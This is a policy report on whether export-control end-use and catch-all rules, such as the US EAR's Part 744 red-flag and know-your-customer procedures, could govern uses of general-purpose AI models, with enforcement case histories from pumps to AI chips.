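# End-use controls as a model for governing general-purpose AI

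## What is an end-use control, and why consider one for AI?

An end-use control is a legal restriction on what people may do with a product, whether or not the law restricts the product itself. Governments developed these controls for trade in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, contain well-known examples from the early 1990s. The European Union's AI Act and some AI companies' usage policies have since taken a similar approach, sorting uses into risk tiers that set duties according to how dangerous a use is. It is still unclear whether anyone can enforce such tiers on a model that people use for thousands of purposes. Export officials have faced a version of this problem for three decades.

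### Item, user and use

A government that wants to restrict a technology with good and bad uses can do so by item, by user or by use. BIS's *Part 732*, the part of the EAR that takes exporters through their obligations step by step, turns these into plain questions: what is it, who will receive it, and what will they do with it? (Exporters must also consider the destination country and any help they give to weapons projects.)

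Waterworks, paper mills and drug factories all need industrial pumps, and so does every stage of chemical weapons production. The US Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid*, a guide to recognising controlled pumps, reports hundreds of manufacturers worldwide.

A list-based control requires a licence for items that the list identifies by their technical features. One entry on the US list covers multiple-seal and seal-less pumps with a maximum flow rate above 0.6 cubic metres an hour, if every surface that touches the chemicals being pumped is made of a corrosion-resistant material such as titanium, glass or a high-nickel alloy. The entry does not cover a typical centrifugal pump with an ordinary shaft seal. The seller can usually tell whether a pump is covered from its nameplate and data sheet, without knowing anything about the buyer.

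User-based controls depend on the end user, the person or organisation that finally uses the product, not the resellers or agents who handle it. BIS publishes an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a risk. A manufacturer may need a licence to send even a basic pump to a listed company.

BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* sets the use-based rule for the same pump. An exporter needs a licence for any item under the EAR, listed or not, if it knows that the item will be used to design, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Export lawyers call this a catch-all control. The exporter can send the ordinary centrifugal pump to most foreign dairies without a licence, but needs one if it knows that the buyer is equipping a nerve-agent plant. The legal meaning of "knows" is broad and includes deliberately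 avoiding the facts.

A list-based control restricts a titanium pump bound for a desalination plant but not an ordinary pump bound for a weapons plant. A use-based rule targets the harm itself, but it depends on facts that the buyer holds and may lie about. In 2011, the pump and valve supplier Flowserve and ten affiliates agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle export charges, according to BIS's *Texas Firm and its Foreign Affiliates Settle 288 Charges of Unlicensed Exports* (2011). Some charges concerned listed items sent without a licence to countries such as China and Malaysia, and others concerned unlisted items that reached Iran and Syria. None of the charges depended on what the buyers did with the goods. The case suggests one reason officials like lists. Shipping papers can show what was exported and where it went, whereas a case about use needs evidence of the buyer's conduct or the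 seller's state of mind.

### One model, three customers

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that people adapt to particular uses after its release. Most older AI systems were built for a single job, such as scoring loan applications, and a regulator could write rules for that job. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the same general-purpose model can help decide who gets hired, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and that each use raises different concerns. A rule aimed at the model can target little except technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, from which a regulator can infer little about any particular harm. They therefore recommend that regulation target uses and their effects.

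A model reaches its final use through at least two parties, and often three. The provider develops the model and makes it available. A deployer, such as a software firm that builds a homework app on the model, uses it in its own work or product. The user, in this example, is the pupil who types the question. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a provider runs its own chatbot. The user knows the purpose and the deployer knows the business, but the provider can change the model or withdraw it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, which works badly when the people responsible lack practical control.

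Suppose one provider sells the same model to a tutor, a recruiter and a weapons laboratory. The tutor uses it to explain reaction rates to a fifteen-year-old, and the main dangers are wrong answers and unsuitable material. The recruiter uses it to analyse videos of job interviews, where a hidden bias could keep people from being hired without their ever learning why. The laboratory wants help making a nerve agent. The tutor and the laboratory may even ask some of the same questions, such as how temperature affects a reaction. If the provider removed the model's knowledge of chemistry to stop the laboratory, the tutor would lose it too.

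The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, follows this logic. It sets prohibitions for all users, extra requirements for uses with an elevated risk of harm to individuals, and further guidelines for certain other cases, including products for minors. It does not categorically exclude any industry. The prohibitions would cover the laboratory's use, and the guidelines on minors might cover the tutor's product. The recruiter's case is less clear. Anthropic requires safeguards such as human oversight and disclosure of AI involvement in areas including employment, but an update to the policy limited those requirements to cases where the model's output is consumer-facing. On that wording, the requirements seem to cover a chatbot that interviews applicants, but may not cover a ranking that one business prepares for another.

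Even when the customer's trade is known, the risk still depends on what they use the AI for. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) distinguishes a broad use case, such as education or law enforcement, from a use, which is the specific problem the AI is meant to solve. A recruiter who asks for a livelier job advertisement poses little risk, but the same recruiter poses much more when using the same account to rank applicants.

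General-purpose AI is also harder to assess than a pump, whose capabilities an engineer can specify. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), observes that dual-use rules try to identify specific uses of a technology, which is hard for general-purpose AI because even testing for its full capabilities is hard. Any list of dangerous uses may therefore be out of date when a new model appears.

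### The 2023 proposal

Export control lists are poorly suited to general-purpose models. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explains that these lists generally cover software when it is "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology when it is "required" for that item's controlled performance. A general-purpose model will often meet neither test. Brockmann adds that controlling every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Catch-all rules avoid the problem because they apply to unlisted items.

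By mid-July 2023, Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf had published *For Export Controls on AI, Don't Forget the "Catch-All" Basics*, a post for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Debate at the time focused on lists of items and named companies, but Weinstein and Wolf drew attention to end-use controls, which they called the third leg of the export control system. They argued that existing rules already covered some uses of AI.

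The argument has three parts. First, the catch-all rules for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons cover any commodity, software or technology, so a person who exports a US-origin model knowing that it will help to develop a missile needs a licence, even if the model is not on a control list. Second, BIS can require a licence even when the exporter does not know of a weapons use. If a foreign company planned to transfer a US-origin model to another firm abroad, and BIS saw a risk that it would be used for missile work, BIS could tell the company that it now needed a licence, and would probably refuse to grant one. Third, a separate rule bars "US persons", who include US citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting the development of these weapons, even if the model they use is foreign, open source or otherwise uncontrolled. BIS used its power over US persons in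 October 2022 to restrict their support for advanced chip production in China.

Weinstein and Wolf admit that the controls have three limits. They do not cover AI work when the people involved do not know of a weapons purpose and BIS has not told them of one. They also do not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction, or activity wholly inside the United States with no foreign person involved.

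Of the three customers, the proposal covers only a foreign weapons laboratory. It does not cover the recruiter, because these rules do not prohibit unfair hiring, and it does not cover anything the tutor is likely to do. Using the same method to govern the whole range of AI uses would require new law. Of the three limits, the knowledge limit is probably the most serious, since a pump exporter usually has at least a purchase order and a delivery address, while an AI provider may have little more than an email address and a payment card.

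Hosted models are a further complication because they stay on computers the provider controls, and customers receive only their answers over the internet. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that those answers can be controlled technology and that the provider is their most plausible exporter. The Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading US developers, and every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled military data. The test was a proof of concept, and nobody built the items to check the answers. According to the article, neither BIS nor the State Department, which controls military exports, had issued authoritative guidance on the matter.

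BIS has meanwhile applied an end-use control to the hardware. Its interim rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced AI chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. So the same chip in the same data centre may or may not need a licence, depending on what it is used for.

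### How a hosted model differs from a shipped pump

Four differences matter for enforcement, and they pull in opposite directions.

The greatest help in applying end-use controls to AI is that the provider keeps the model. A pump maker loses control of the pump once it ships, and chip exporters are in much the same position. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes end-use verification for chips as mainly a matter of screening before the sale, when the seller compares the declared use with the customer's real business. A provider that hosts its model can keep records of requests, change what the model will do and cut off a customer at any time. Cutting off access can affect more users than intended. In June 2026, a US government letter required a licence before any foreign person received two Anthropic models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts that the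 company disabled the models for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality at short notice. A provider that publishes its model's parameters for download gives up this control.

It also helps that each request is a new transaction. A pump seller can assess the buyer only once, but an AI provider can judge each request in light of earlier ones, and can refuse the fortieth after granting thirty-nine. However, the provider holds almost all the evidence. Shipments and meetings leave traces that an outside investigator can find, but a conversation with a model leaves very few, as the Just Security article notes.

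The volume of model output makes enforcement difficult. An expert can take hours to decide whether a piece of technical information falls under export control, and models produce far more answers than experts could review, so software has to do nearly all the checking. Rare misuse is then hard to pick out from false alarms. If a provider handles 100 million requests a day and 100 of them come from weapons projects, a filter that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests will produce about 100,000 false alarms a day alongside 99 real ones.

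The other difficulty is that a customer can change how they use a model in seconds. Moving a pump from a dairy to a weapons plant requires disconnecting, transporting and reinstalling it, whereas a customer who passed every check as a chemistry tutor needs only to type a different question. Screening before the sale, the main tool for exported chips, is therefore much less useful for a hosted model, and the provider has to rely on monitoring use after the sale.

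### What counts as enforcement

Enforcement here means detecting, attributing and stopping or penalising prohibited or high-risk uses often enough to change behaviour. Detection means that somebody with the power to act learns of the use. Attribution means connecting the use to a person or organisation. Without it, a provider can close an account and the same customer can return under another name. When the law permits a high-risk use, such as the recruiter's, enforcement means stopping or penalising that use only when it lacks the required safeguards.

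"Often enough" is a standard short of perfection, and it varies with the customer. A recruiting firm that would gain *G* by ignoring the rules, with a probability *p* of being caught and a loss *L* if it is, has a financial reason to comply when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If the fine is large, occasional detection may be enough. A foreign weapons laboratory may be beyond the reach of any fine, so the only option is to stop it, and a single success by the laboratory can matter more than a hundred refusals. A control can also change behaviour for the worse. If the recruiter loses one account and moves to a less careful provider, the first provider has enforced its policy, but the applicants are no better protected.

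## How do catch-all rules and red flags work?

Export officials cannot track every product after it leaves the factory, so the law relies on sellers to detect much of the misuse. A catch-all rule makes sellers responsible for what they know about the buyer's purpose. If ignorance were always a defence, sellers could easily escape the rule, and much of the detail in the US system exists to prevent that.

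### Why governments added catch-all rules

The United States first used catch-all controls in the early 1980s, for nuclear end uses. In *"Catch All" Controls*, the Commerce Department analyst Brian Nilsson (2000) traced them to a 1970s worry that others could make weapons of mass destruction from common goods that needed no licence.

In 1981 Iraqi officials chose to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, an old method, partly because the main equipment and software for it were not on suppliers' nuclear control lists. By 1991 they had bought machine tools, presses, furnaces and chemical equipment without their suppliers or Western intelligence agencies discovering the programme, according to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of National Export Control Regulations and Laws*, on the website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. The programme's full extent emerged only after UN-mandated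 inspections began in April 1991.

Some sellers helped buyers get around the control lists. In 1985 the West German export office refused H+H Metalform a licence for a metal-forming machine. The company had said the machine would make train brake cylinders, but the suspected use was rocket casings or centrifuge parts. H+H applied again for an equally capable machine with a lower stated power rating, which needed no licence, and the office approved it. According to a German lawyer, the office had about 85 staff to process 100,000 applications in 1988, or nearly 1,200 each. Officials often accepted a declared end use without questioning it.

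Governments shortened their export control lists as the Cold War ended. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. In July 1990 Cocom, the group through which Japan, Australia and most NATO members coordinated export controls, dropped thirty categories of equipment, including a type of furnace that Iraq had on order. The White House stopped the shipment when the furnaces were already in crates, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*.

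In December 1990 the White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater (1990), announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the nuclear catch-all to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. In *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*, President George H. W. Bush (1991) described the central rule, still a proposal at the time, which would require a licence for anything an exporter "knows or is informed" is destined for such a weapons project. Nilsson presented the initiative as a way to compensate for the shorter control lists. By his figures, unlisted items made up more than 95 per cent of US exports.

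### The rules in Part 744

These rules are now in Part 744 of the EAR. A seller whose pump is not on the control list still has to check the pump's use and user against each rule.

The eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* requires a licence for any item under the EAR if the exporter knows it will be used, directly or indirectly, in work on nuclear explosives. The same applies to items for reactors and certain other facilities outside international safeguards, and for sensitive plants, such as those that separate isotopes or reprocess spent fuel, even if they are under safeguards. A group of countries is exempt. Sections 744.3 and 744.4 contain the equivalent rules for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons, respectively.

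The scope of the military rules varies by country. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers every item that the exporter knows is for a military use or user in Russia or Belarus. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only the items listed in a separate supplement. "Military end user" includes national police forces and any company whose work supports military uses. BIS publishes an incomplete list of these users, so exporters have to judge unlisted buyers themselves.

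The rule for military intelligence covers any item. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists agencies such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. An exporter that knows it is supplying one of them needs a licence even for an office printer, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* contains the limits that Weinstein and Wolf described. It requires US persons to get a licence before providing "support" to military-intelligence users or weapons projects. Support includes moving foreign-made items between foreign countries and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the prohibited use. An American engineer who repairs a foreign pump at a foreign nerve-agent plant without a licence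 therefore breaks the rule, even if she exports nothing. The breadth of "service" matters for AI companies that host their models.

Nilsson recalled that when the catch-all rules were new, exporters complained that they did not know which buyers worried the government. Officials responded with the "informed" process. In an is-informed letter, BIS notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export or customer because of an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a prohibited activity. Diversion is the movement of lawfully sold goods to a prohibited user, place or use. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must issue or direct the notice. The notice may be oral, but a signed version must follow within two working days.

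Under BIS's general instructions for Part 744, goods already in transit must stop until the exporter has a licence. Exporters who know of a prohibited use must apply for a licence whether or not BIS has sent them a letter.

### What a seller "knows"

Without a letter, whether a catch-all rule applies depends almost entirely on the meaning of "know". The EAR's definition, which Export Law Blog quotes in full, includes both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer such awareness from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or "willful avoidance of facts". The definition also covers variants such as "reason to know".

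A pump maker has positive knowledge if the buyer's drawings show a nerve-agent plant. It may be aware of a high probability of weapons use if the buyer shares an office and a director with a known weapons institute, and the order matches equipment the institute has been seeking. It does not "know" of a weapons use merely because any pump could end up in a weapons plant. The definition does not quantify "high probability", so a seller in a doubtful case cannot be sure whether its suspicion counts as knowledge.

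The same test has been part of US anti-bribery law since 1988 and of the EAR since 1996, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, which says the test is aimed at wilful blindness. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the phrase "high probability", but the phrase stayed in the EAR.

### From red flag to decision

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "know your customer" guidance, turns this standard into a procedure. The seller first looks for red flags, abnormal circumstances that suggest goods may be headed for an inappropriate use, user or destination. BIS gives 29 examples. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer turning down routine installation, and a customer offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance. Many of the later examples concern chipmaking,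 and some are quite specific, such as a bridge or tunnel between a customer's building and an advanced chip plant.

A seller that sees no red flags can generally rely on what the customer says without checking it. Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination. It then reassesses all the information it has. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the flag. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application, and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

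Such a system could reward firms for learning as little as possible, so BIS warns them not to "self-blind". For example, a company must not instruct its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Doing so gives no protection from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. BIS may also attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so managers cannot avoid liability by leaving awkward facts with junior staff. BIS expects companies to have procedures that bring such facts to senior officials.

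The duty to ask begins well before the seller "knows" that an order is for a prohibited use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one order in 1,000 for ordinary pumps is really for a weapons plant, and that a vague purpose and an odd delivery address together are 50 times as common among those orders as among honest ones. An order with both signs then has about a 5 per cent chance of being for a weapons plant, which few people would call a high probability. Asking who will use the pumps is useful even if the buyer refuses to say. If, among orders with both signs, such refusals are 20 times as common from weapons buyers as from honest ones, a refusal raises the chance to about 50 per cent.

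The procedure has an obvious gap. A buyer with an established office, a plausible purpose and an ordinary address may raise no red flags, and the seller can then lawfully rely on what the buyer says.

### Statements, licences and penalties

An end-user statement is the buyer's signed account of who will use the goods and for what. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), written for chip sellers, suggests that the customer give its line of business, its role in the sale, the end user's name, the installation address and the location of its parent company's headquarters. The customer would also say whether it will use, stock or resell the goods, and promise to follow the EAR and pass the same obligations on to its own customers.

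A dishonest buyer can sign such a form as easily as an honest one, so a signature cannot resolve a seller's existing doubts about whether the buyer is genuine. The form still gives the seller particular facts to check, and a false answer may later be evidence against the buyer.

When an exporter applies for a licence, the Commerce Department consults other agencies, most often the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. For nuclear cases, reviewers consider whether the item suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. They also consider the assurances offered, any history of clandestine purchasing, and the importing country's non-proliferation record.

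Reviewers can approve a sale subject to conditions. In December 1990 President Bush approved several of the applications to export high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, but required strict safeguards to keep the computers in peaceful civilian use. Such conditions let officials allow sales they would otherwise have to refuse, but someone has to check later that the buyer complies.

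BIS can punish violations with fines and loss of export privileges, and criminal cases can end in prison. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) quotes a 2025 BIS warning about Chinese-made AI chips that lists all three penalties. For a company that sells mainly abroad, losing the right to export could cost far more than a fine.

### One pump order, from inquiry to decision

Suppose a US manufacturer receives an order for ten small centrifugal pumps that no list entry covers. The buyer is a foreign trading company that registered four months ago. It gives the purpose as "industrial use" and the delivery address as a freight forwarder's warehouse near a port. None of the names appears on a restricted-party list, and the country is not under embargo. If there were no red flags, the manufacturer could ship the pumps without a licence.

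The order has three red flags, so the sales manager puts it on hold and asks for the trader's business licence, the end user's name and the installation address.

| Red flag | An answer that clears it | An answer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| New company with no track record | A business licence, named owners and a purchase contract with an established paper mill | A new website and a promise of larger orders |
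| "Industrial use" | The mill will use the pumps for wash water, and its flow and pressure figures match the pumps | "Various customers", or a process for which the pumps are unsuitable |
| Delivery to a freight forwarder | A booking for onward transport to the mill, where a named engineer expects the pumps | "We will collect them ourselves" |

The manager should look up the mill's telephone number independently, because a number supplied by the trader may lead to an accomplice. If the mill confirms the order, the manufacturer can keep a record of the answers, obtain a signed end-user statement and ship without a licence.

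Now suppose the trader says that its customer's identity is confidential. An honest trader might say this to keep the manufacturer from selling to the customer directly. But the manufacturer still does not know who will use the pumps or where, so it should decline the order, or apply for a licence and let BIS decide.

A third trader might name a chemical works instead. One of the manufacturer's service engineers remembers hearing on a visit there that it supplied a chemical weapons programme, but never tells the sales manager. BIS could still attribute the engineer's knowledge to the company. If what the engineer heard amounts to awareness of a high probability that the pump will be used for chemical weapons, the company needs a licence under § 744.4, even for a basic pump.

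### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS adapted this procedure to advanced chips and AI training. The same day, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips. The law firm Miller & Chevalier concluded in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that some exports might become simpler, but the government now expected companies to investigate their customers more closely.

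BIS added eleven red flags. One is a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and another is a customer whose orders increased significantly after that. Others resemble the warning signs in the pump order, such as an unknown installation address, a company with almost no online presence, or an end user whose address is a law office or virtual office. A residential address is a red flag if the order is too large for personal use. Another red flag is that the seller cannot find out where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.

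Two of the remaining flags concern data centres. In one, the data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips. In the other, a company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS recommends that sellers get the data centre to attest in writing that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can run the servers. Ideally, sellers should visit the site or have independent auditors confirm the attestation. Data centres of 10 megawatts or more deserve extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts can power roughly 5,000 to 10,000 chips, assuming one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Companies that rent out computing power should also attest that they are not providing access to advanced chips to train AI models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.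 Reluctance to attest may be a red flag. A site inspection can confirm the power supply but not what a remote customer is training.

In a separate policy statement, BIS (2025) explained when AI training could fall under Part 744. A company may need a licence to export chips to a data-centre operator if it knows the operator will train a model for a party headquartered in one of those countries, and that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence use. The same applies to chips already in a data centre, because the EAR treats a change of end use or end user within a country as a transfer. US persons who support such training may also need a licence. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had not violated the EAR.

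The difficult part is knowing what the model will be used for, because a general-purpose model may not exist when the seller ships the chips, and its developer may not have decided on all its uses. Hughes Hubbard expects BIS to rely on the "high probability" part of the definition of knowledge in future cases. Miller & Chevalier thinks the warning itself may help BIS attribute knowledge to data-centre operators with Chinese customers. BIS's November 2026 data-centre rule relies less on predicting a model's use, because it depends mainly on where customers are headquartered.

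### The European version

Regulation 2021/821, which replaced the European Union's earlier dual-use rules (European Union, 2021), also contains catch-all controls. Three predate the regulation, according to SIPRI. They cover weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. Article 5 added a fourth, for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

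Under Article 5, an exporter needs authorisation if a national authority informs it that its items may be intended for such a use, much as it would after an is-informed letter in the United States. The exporter must also notify the authority if it is "aware, according to its due diligence findings", that the items are intended for such a use. The authority then decides whether to require authorisation, whereas a US exporter that knows of a prohibited use under Part 744 needs a licence without any such decision.

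The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) define "aware" as having positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. This looks narrower than the US test, which requires only awareness of a high probability of misuse. But the EU guidelines also require exporters to take steps to learn about the risks, whereas a US seller that sees no red flags generally need not investigate. Helder, Klaui and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, point out that one warning sign in the guidelines is marketing material that emphasises an item's covert capabilities.

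Article 5 would probably not cover most general-purpose AI models. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which under the guidelines means that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design. A complete system that combines cameras with AI could still qualify. SIPRI finds it unclear whether facial recognition qualifies when the public can see the cameras. In October 2024, SIPRI reported that authorities had made little use of Article 5, probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the final guidelines did not include the case studies.

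## How well have end-use controls held up in trade?

The United States has long licensed goods by user and use, and the public record consists mostly of failures. Many of the best-documented cases involve listed items, but the outcome usually depended on whether the stated user and use were real, which also matters under a catch-all rule.

### Machine tools for a factory nobody built

In 1994 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing a plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had made aircraft and missiles for the US military. It arranged to sell the plant's machine tools to CATIC, a Chinese state-owned aviation company. According to *Export Controls: Sensitive Machine Tool Exports to China*, a 1996 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, CATIC was to use the tools at a machining centre to make parts for commercial aircraft. The Commerce Department approved the sale in September 1994,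 with conditions meant to limit the risk of diversion.

The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds* reports that the Beijing machining centre did not exist when Commerce granted the licences and was never built. Some of the more sophisticated tools went to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles as well as civilian products. A later indictment charged that CATIC had sold some of the equipment to Nanchang before anyone applied for the licences. It also charged that McDonnell Douglas had hidden from officials that its $1 billion contract to build 40 airliners in China was in jeopardy. The applications described a factory still to be built, so finding an empty site in 1994 would not have exposed the lie.

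McDonnell Douglas told the government about the diversion in April 1995, and Commerce's enforcement office took another six months to open an investigation. The case against the company ended in November 2001 with a $2.12 million civil penalty for false statements, the largest the law allowed for the alleged violations, according to USINFO's *McDonnell Douglas Fined for Violating Export Control Laws*. TAL Industries, a CATIC subsidiary, pleaded no contest to a felony charge of making false statements and received a $1 million fine and five years' probation, according to USINFO's *Chinese Company To Pay Fine for Export License Violations*. Together the two penalties came to about 0.3 per cent of the airliner contract's value.

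### Computers licensed by buyer

High-performance computers are the closest precedent for general-purpose AI, since the same machine could forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into tiers and measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a tier that included Russia, China and India, a seller needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or worked on weapons, but only above 7,000 if the buyer and use were civilian. For computers between those two limits, the seller had to decide whether the buyer and use were civilian.

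The rule failed within a year. Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without a licence, and IBM machines reached a second laboratory, Arzamas-16, through a reseller. Russia's minister of atomic energy announced the sales in early 1997, before any inspector had discovered them. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

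Congress then required exporters to notify the government before selling such computers to these countries, and required Commerce to inspect the machines after delivery. But ordinary computers kept getting faster, and successive presidents raised the licensing threshold, which reached 190,000 MTOPS by 2002. A 2006 GAO report found that the president's justification for the threshold did not fully address the requirements Congress had set. The government never found a dependable way to tell civilian from military buyers, and it mostly stopped trying except for the most powerful machines.

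### What inspectors could see

In an end-use check, officials inspect, before or after delivery, whether an item is what the buyer said it was and where the buyer said it would be. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined the checks that Commerce made after delivery in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Commerce had approved 7,680 licences for "countries of concern", including China, India, Israel and Russia, and 99 per cent of them carried conditions, such as limits on how the buyer could use the item. Commerce completed these checks for 428 of the licences, or about 6 per cent.

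Even a completed check could miss a great deal. In 104 of the 428 checks, officials visited the importer's office instead of the end user's, and they still rated 57 of those favourable. They also gave favourable ratings to 62 checks in which no agent saw the item. In one check, a Russian company had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations, and all but one were in the field when the agents came. The agents relied on the company's account of how it was using the rest.

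Conditions on use were even harder to check. Of the agents who made the visits and replied to a GAO survey, more than three-quarters had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that together accounted for 89 per cent of the checks. Only five of the 25 foreign companies GAO contacted had a copy of their licence conditions. Some Indian firms thought "conditions" meant the terms of sale. China also limited the number of visits each year.

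Commerce objected that GAO overstated the role of these checks in ensuring compliance, although Commerce's own guidance called them the first line of defence. One example in GAO's report shows that the checks can work. In February 2003, a team of government engineers spent a day learning about some chipmaking tools, then examined the tools in China and found that the buyer had complied.

Two decades later, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found even more basic problems. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 174 post-delivery checks in fiscal 2024 against nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in 10,000. This figure cannot be compared with GAO's 6 per cent, because most exports need no licence and many are harmless. More worryingly, of 642 checks that BIS selected between 2020 and 2024, 99 were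 still open in its case system, and officials had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned of this backlog from the auditors. Staff had also failed to put Chinese companies on an internal watch list after 13 unsatisfactory checks.

### Western chips in Russian weapons

In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported at least 450 foreign-made components in 27 Russian military systems, most of them from US companies. Investigators had found them by taking apart missiles, drones and radios captured or shot down in Ukraine. Many of the parts were cheap chips that manufacturers sell by the million for ordinary electronics. Finding one in a missile does not prove that anyone broke the law, because Russia could have bought it years earlier, when the sale needed no licence.

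After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS imposed strict controls on dual-use exports to Russia and Belarus and began refusing licences as a matter of policy. The remaining risk was mostly resale through other countries. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) reports 676 Russia-related end-use checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Inspectors rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, and could not complete the other 94, sometimes because they could not find the business.

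The BIS staff who chose which shipments to inspect searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. One looked at the previous twelve months of transactions and another at the previous five years, and most did not know about or use the agency's targeting guide. BIS opened 290 cases over Russia and Belarus in those two years and had closed only seven, too few for the auditors to judge how well it was punishing violations. A case generally takes four to five years.

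### Cadence and the university behind the front company

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. Its Chinese subsidiary supplied CSCC, a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Cadence and the subsidiary exported design tools at least 59 times before ending the relationship in September 2020, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc.* (2025).

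The warning signs were plain. CSCC and NUDT shared personnel, Cadence's equipment was on NUDT's campus, and some messages mentioned NUDT directly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that employees used euphemisms and Chinese characters to disguise the dealings, and that Cadence's compliance staff missed the red flags or did not adequately escalate them.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. BIS imposed a $95 million penalty (*Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2025), and the criminal fine and forfeiture brought the total to more than $140 million after credits. The penalties were large, but the agreement came almost five years after the last sale, and the university had the tools in the meantime.

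### AI chips smuggled to China

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers could still ship to much of Southeast Asia without a licence, so a false statement about the end user was enough to get the chips out of the United States.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by a US manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. One of the three was the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false documents presented it as the end user. It also alleges that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at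 least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

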